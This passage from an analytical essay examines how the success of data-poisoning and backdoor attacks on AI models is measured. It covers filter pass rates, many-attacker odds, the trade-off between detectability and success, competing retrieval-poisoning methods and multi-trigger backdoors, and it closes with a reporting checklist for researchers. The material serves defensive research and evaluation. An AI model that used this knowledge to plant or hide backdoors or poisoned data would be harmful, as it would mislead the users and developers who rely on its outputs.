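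Multiplying averages is also a mistake if an attack's chance of passing the filters is related to its chance of working afterwards. Suppose half of all attacks use crude text, which passes the filters 10% of the time and then works 95% of the time. The other half use subtler text, which passes 90% of the time and then works 30% of the time. If one study measured the average pass rate (50%) and another the average success rate (62.5%), multiplying them would give 31%. But only 18% of attacks both pass and work, because the filters remove most of the crude attacks, which are the most likely to work. If the subtler attacks were also the stronger ones, multiplying the averages would underestimate the combined rate.

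It also matters whether the rates apply to a whole attack or to each page. If 30% of an attacker's pages are collected and half of those pass the filters, 1,000 pages leave 150 documents in the training data. That might be too few even for Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. An attacker with more pages could make up for the losses, in which case collection and filtering affect how many pages the attack needs more than its chance of success.

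### Rare success at scale

An 8.6% chance can still mean a lot of harm. If the trigger appears in 10,000 conversations, the chain gives an expected 855 failures. But the most likely number is zero, because collection, filtering and training happen once for the whole model, not separately for each conversation. There is a 91% chance that the poison never takes effect in the released model, and a 9% chance that it does and about 9,500 conversations go wrong. The average of 855 is useful for comparing the expected harm with the cost of preventing it, but it is a poor prediction of the actual number of failures.

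A developer may also face many attackers. If ten of them each have a 9% chance of getting a working backdoor into the model, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.91^{10}$, or about 61%. The developer would probably have a poisoned model even though most of the attackers would fail. In practice, their chances would be correlated, since one weak filter could let in all ten.

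A 95% success rate in the laboratory is a fair warning to a developer deciding what to fix, even if the other numbers are unknown, because it shows that training offers little protection once the poison is in the data. The 8.6% depends partly on the developer's precautions, and would double to 17.1% if the developer saw the low figure and stopped filtering.

Similar reasoning justifies tests in which the attacker knows everything about the system. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that these tests make very strong assumptions. They say the main reasons to run such tests are to check a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. A high success rate in such a test is a good reason to look for a defence, but it doesn't estimate how often real attacks will succeed.

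### Different attackers, different successes

Even with every probability in the chain known, the result would mean different things to different attackers:

| Attacker | What counts as success | How a 95% success rate could still mean failure | How a low rate could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | One organisation's system leaks something, and nobody notices | Someone finds the backdoor before it is used | One success among many attempts |
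| Propagandist | Many people see a claim and come to believe it | Hardly anyone asks about the subject | Millions of people ask |
| Vandal | The model becomes worse for everyone | The developer notices and keeps the old version | Small damage spreads over billions of answers |
| Protester | The public or the company pays attention | Nobody ever hears about it | The attempt itself makes the news |

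Some people who poison data don't need it to reach a model. Hershkovitz describes artists who use Nightshade, a tool for poisoning their own images, to resist companies that collect their work without permission. If a company's filter recognises the altered images and throws them out, the attack has failed by the chain above. But an artist who wanted the company to leave the work alone could reasonably call it a success. Vassilev and colleagues warn that malicious users could also do harm with software made to protect artists' copyright.

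Researchers therefore need to state the attacker's aim before choosing the measures. Hershkovitz says that "true operational success requires that the attack remain hidden", but this requirement fits the aims of a spy better than those of most protesters.

### Trade-offs and single scores

Improving one measure can make another worse. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers commonly treat a success rate above 90% as the benchmark for success, and that using more poison usually helps an attack reach it. But the gains shrink as more poison is added, and in one attack they reviewed, the success rate rose steeply as poison went from 1% to 5% of the data, then improved little up to 40%. Extra poison also tends to lower clean performance, typically by 1–2%.

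Using more poison can also make an attack easier to detect. Vassilev and colleagues report that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it, and they describe a trade-off between an attack's success and its detectability. If a study reports the highest success rate from one setting and the lowest detection rate from another, no single attack achieved both results.

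Combining the measures into a single score hides these choices. Here are two attacks with invented results, treating the three measures as independent:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate straight after training | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of escaping the developer's check | 20% | 70% |
| Share of the success that survives further training | 80% | 60% |
| **Average of the three** | **65%** | **63%** |
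| **All three multiplied** | **15%** | **25%** |
| **Multiplied, leaving out detection** | **76%** | **36%** |

Attack A has the higher average, but B is better for a spy, who needs the backdoor to work, last and stay hidden. A is much better for a protester who doesn't mind detection. Which of the three scores to use depends on what the attacker needs.

A single score can help a developer with 200 known weaknesses decide which to fix first. A developer who has the profile, meaning all the separate results, can calculate a score that fits the attackers it is worried about, but can't work out the profile from a score alone.

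Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend testing a defence on several qualities at once and showing the results on a Pareto plot, a graph with one quality on each axis. A defence is a poor choice if another does better on one quality without doing worse on the other, so the real options are the defences that remain. When Chaudhari and colleagues tried to repair a model with preference training, for example, no version was better at both resisting the attack and doing mathematics, so the choice depends on how much mathematical ability the developer is willing to lose.

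### When several attackers compete

A success rate normally comes from a test with one attacker. Hershkovitz writes that when several attackers target a system at once, apparently weaker attacks can beat stronger ones. The footnote to this claim lists seven works, including the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which compared attacks one at a time. It omits the study that matches the claim most closely, *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

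Chen and colleagues studied retrieval contamination, not poisoned training data. They measured how often each of seven published attack methods made a question-answering system give a chosen wrong answer. They then ran a simulated competition in which two or more methods targeted the same question, each with a different wrong answer, and swapped the answers between methods so that none benefited from an easy one.

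| Method | Success rate alone | Success rate in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, with knowledge of the search component | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, without that knowledge | 73.8% | 7.6% |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 6.2% |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 0.6% |

The two best methods were almost equal when tested alone, but in competition one succeeded nearly five times as often as the other. To summarise the contests, Chen and colleagues gave each method a strength $\theta$, and modelled the chance that method $i$ beats method $j$ as

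$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The top two methods had strengths of 1.69 and 0.11, which gives GASLITE about an 83% chance of beating its nearest rival.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that competition can reverse rankings. In contests between two methods, CorpusPoison beat three methods that had done better alone. In the larger simulation, however, only AdvDecoding and the weaker version of PoisonedRAG swapped places. The success rate alone predicted the overall order fairly well, but it was a poor guide to how much each method would lose. Competition doesn't necessarily protect users, who get a wrong answer whichever attacker wins.

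The evidence on poisoned training data is older and more mixed. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers on data from up to five attackers, each with a different trigger. On handwritten digits, a single attacker succeeded 95.3% of the time. With two attackers, the rates were 55.0% and 51.1%, and with five they were between 5.0% and 13.3%. Since there were ten possible digits, the rates with five attackers are about what one might see with no backdoor. The researchers suggest that defenders could exploit this effect by adding artificial attackers.

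Interference between the triggers may not be the whole explanation, because the attackers together always supplied 60% of the data, so each of the five contributed only a fifth as much as a lone attacker. When all five poisoned more of their data, every success rate fell to about 3%, which fits Datta and colleagues' claim that attackers can't make up for the effect this way. But when only one of the five doubled its poison setting, which also enlarged its trigger, that attacker's success rate rose to 98.3%.

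In other experiments, attacks coexisted or even helped each other. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes an attack that a traffic sign classifier didn't learn at all when it was the only attack, but that succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside others. Clean accuracy fell only slightly. In language models, *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that several triggers can coexist without weakening each other. The two language-switching backdoors in the Gaperon models also worked side by side. Developers therefore can't assume that simultaneous attacks will interfere with each other.

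### What researchers measure and what they should state

Fendley and colleagues counted how many of the 65 papers in their review contributed to each of eight topics. A paper could count towards several:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the poisoned data or the model's behaviour | 39 | 60% |
| Surviving defences | 35 | 54% |
| Using little poison | 28 | 43% |
| Using concepts, such as a topic or a style, in place of fixed words | 27 | 42% |
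| Attacking unusual tasks, such as image generation | 26 | 40% |
| Surviving further training | 23 | 35% |
| Surviving a change of task | 20 | 31% |
| Keeping the labels correct | 15 | 23% |

Researchers study detection and defences more often than whether poisoning survives further training or new tasks. No category covers attribution, exposure or effects on decisions. The counts show which topics papers studied, not how well they measured them, and don't include persistence studies from 2026, such as the one by Hu and colleagues.

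In their review, Fendley and colleagues also found that papers often leave the attacker's knowledge unstated. Readers may have to work out from the experiments whether the attacker knows what the victim will use the model for. The reviewers ask researchers to state what the attacker knows. They also note that almost nobody has studied poisoning by deletion, in which an attacker removes training data. The usual measures of efficiency don't suit such an attack, because its poison count would be zero.

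Describing an attack in the terms of NIST's taxonomy means stating five things: the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The taxonomy is voluntary and doesn't set rules for reporting experiments, but using it can reveal assumptions that aren't visible in a success rate. For example, Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker must control some of the training data and also some of the inputs after training. The invented chain above has no step for the second requirement, because it starts with conversations that already contain the trigger.

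Stating these assumptions would also make studies easier to compare. Vassilev and colleagues call results in the field "routinely incomparable", because papers rely on different assumptions and methods and there are few reliable benchmarks. The taxonomy deliberately leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept, and its five headings don't cover what happens after the model misbehaves. A complete report of a poisoning experiment should therefore contain:

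- **Aim:** what the attacker wants, and what would count as failure.
- **Threat model:** NIST's five items, with any evidence that a real outsider could have the assumed access.
- **Amount and cost:** the poison count, the poison rate, the size of the training set, and the likely cost of placing the data.
- **Success:** rates for the poisoned model and a matching clean one, per attempt and over repeated attempts, with the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and the variation between training runs.
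- **Collateral damage:** ordinary performance, behaviour on near-trigger inputs, and results for the groups and topics most likely to suffer.
- **Detection:** the exact check, its threshold and its false-alarm rate.
- **Persistence:** success before and after each later stage of training, with the same measurements for the clean model.
- **Effects outside the laboratory:** any evidence on attribution, exposure and decisions, or a plain statement that the researchers didn't measure them.
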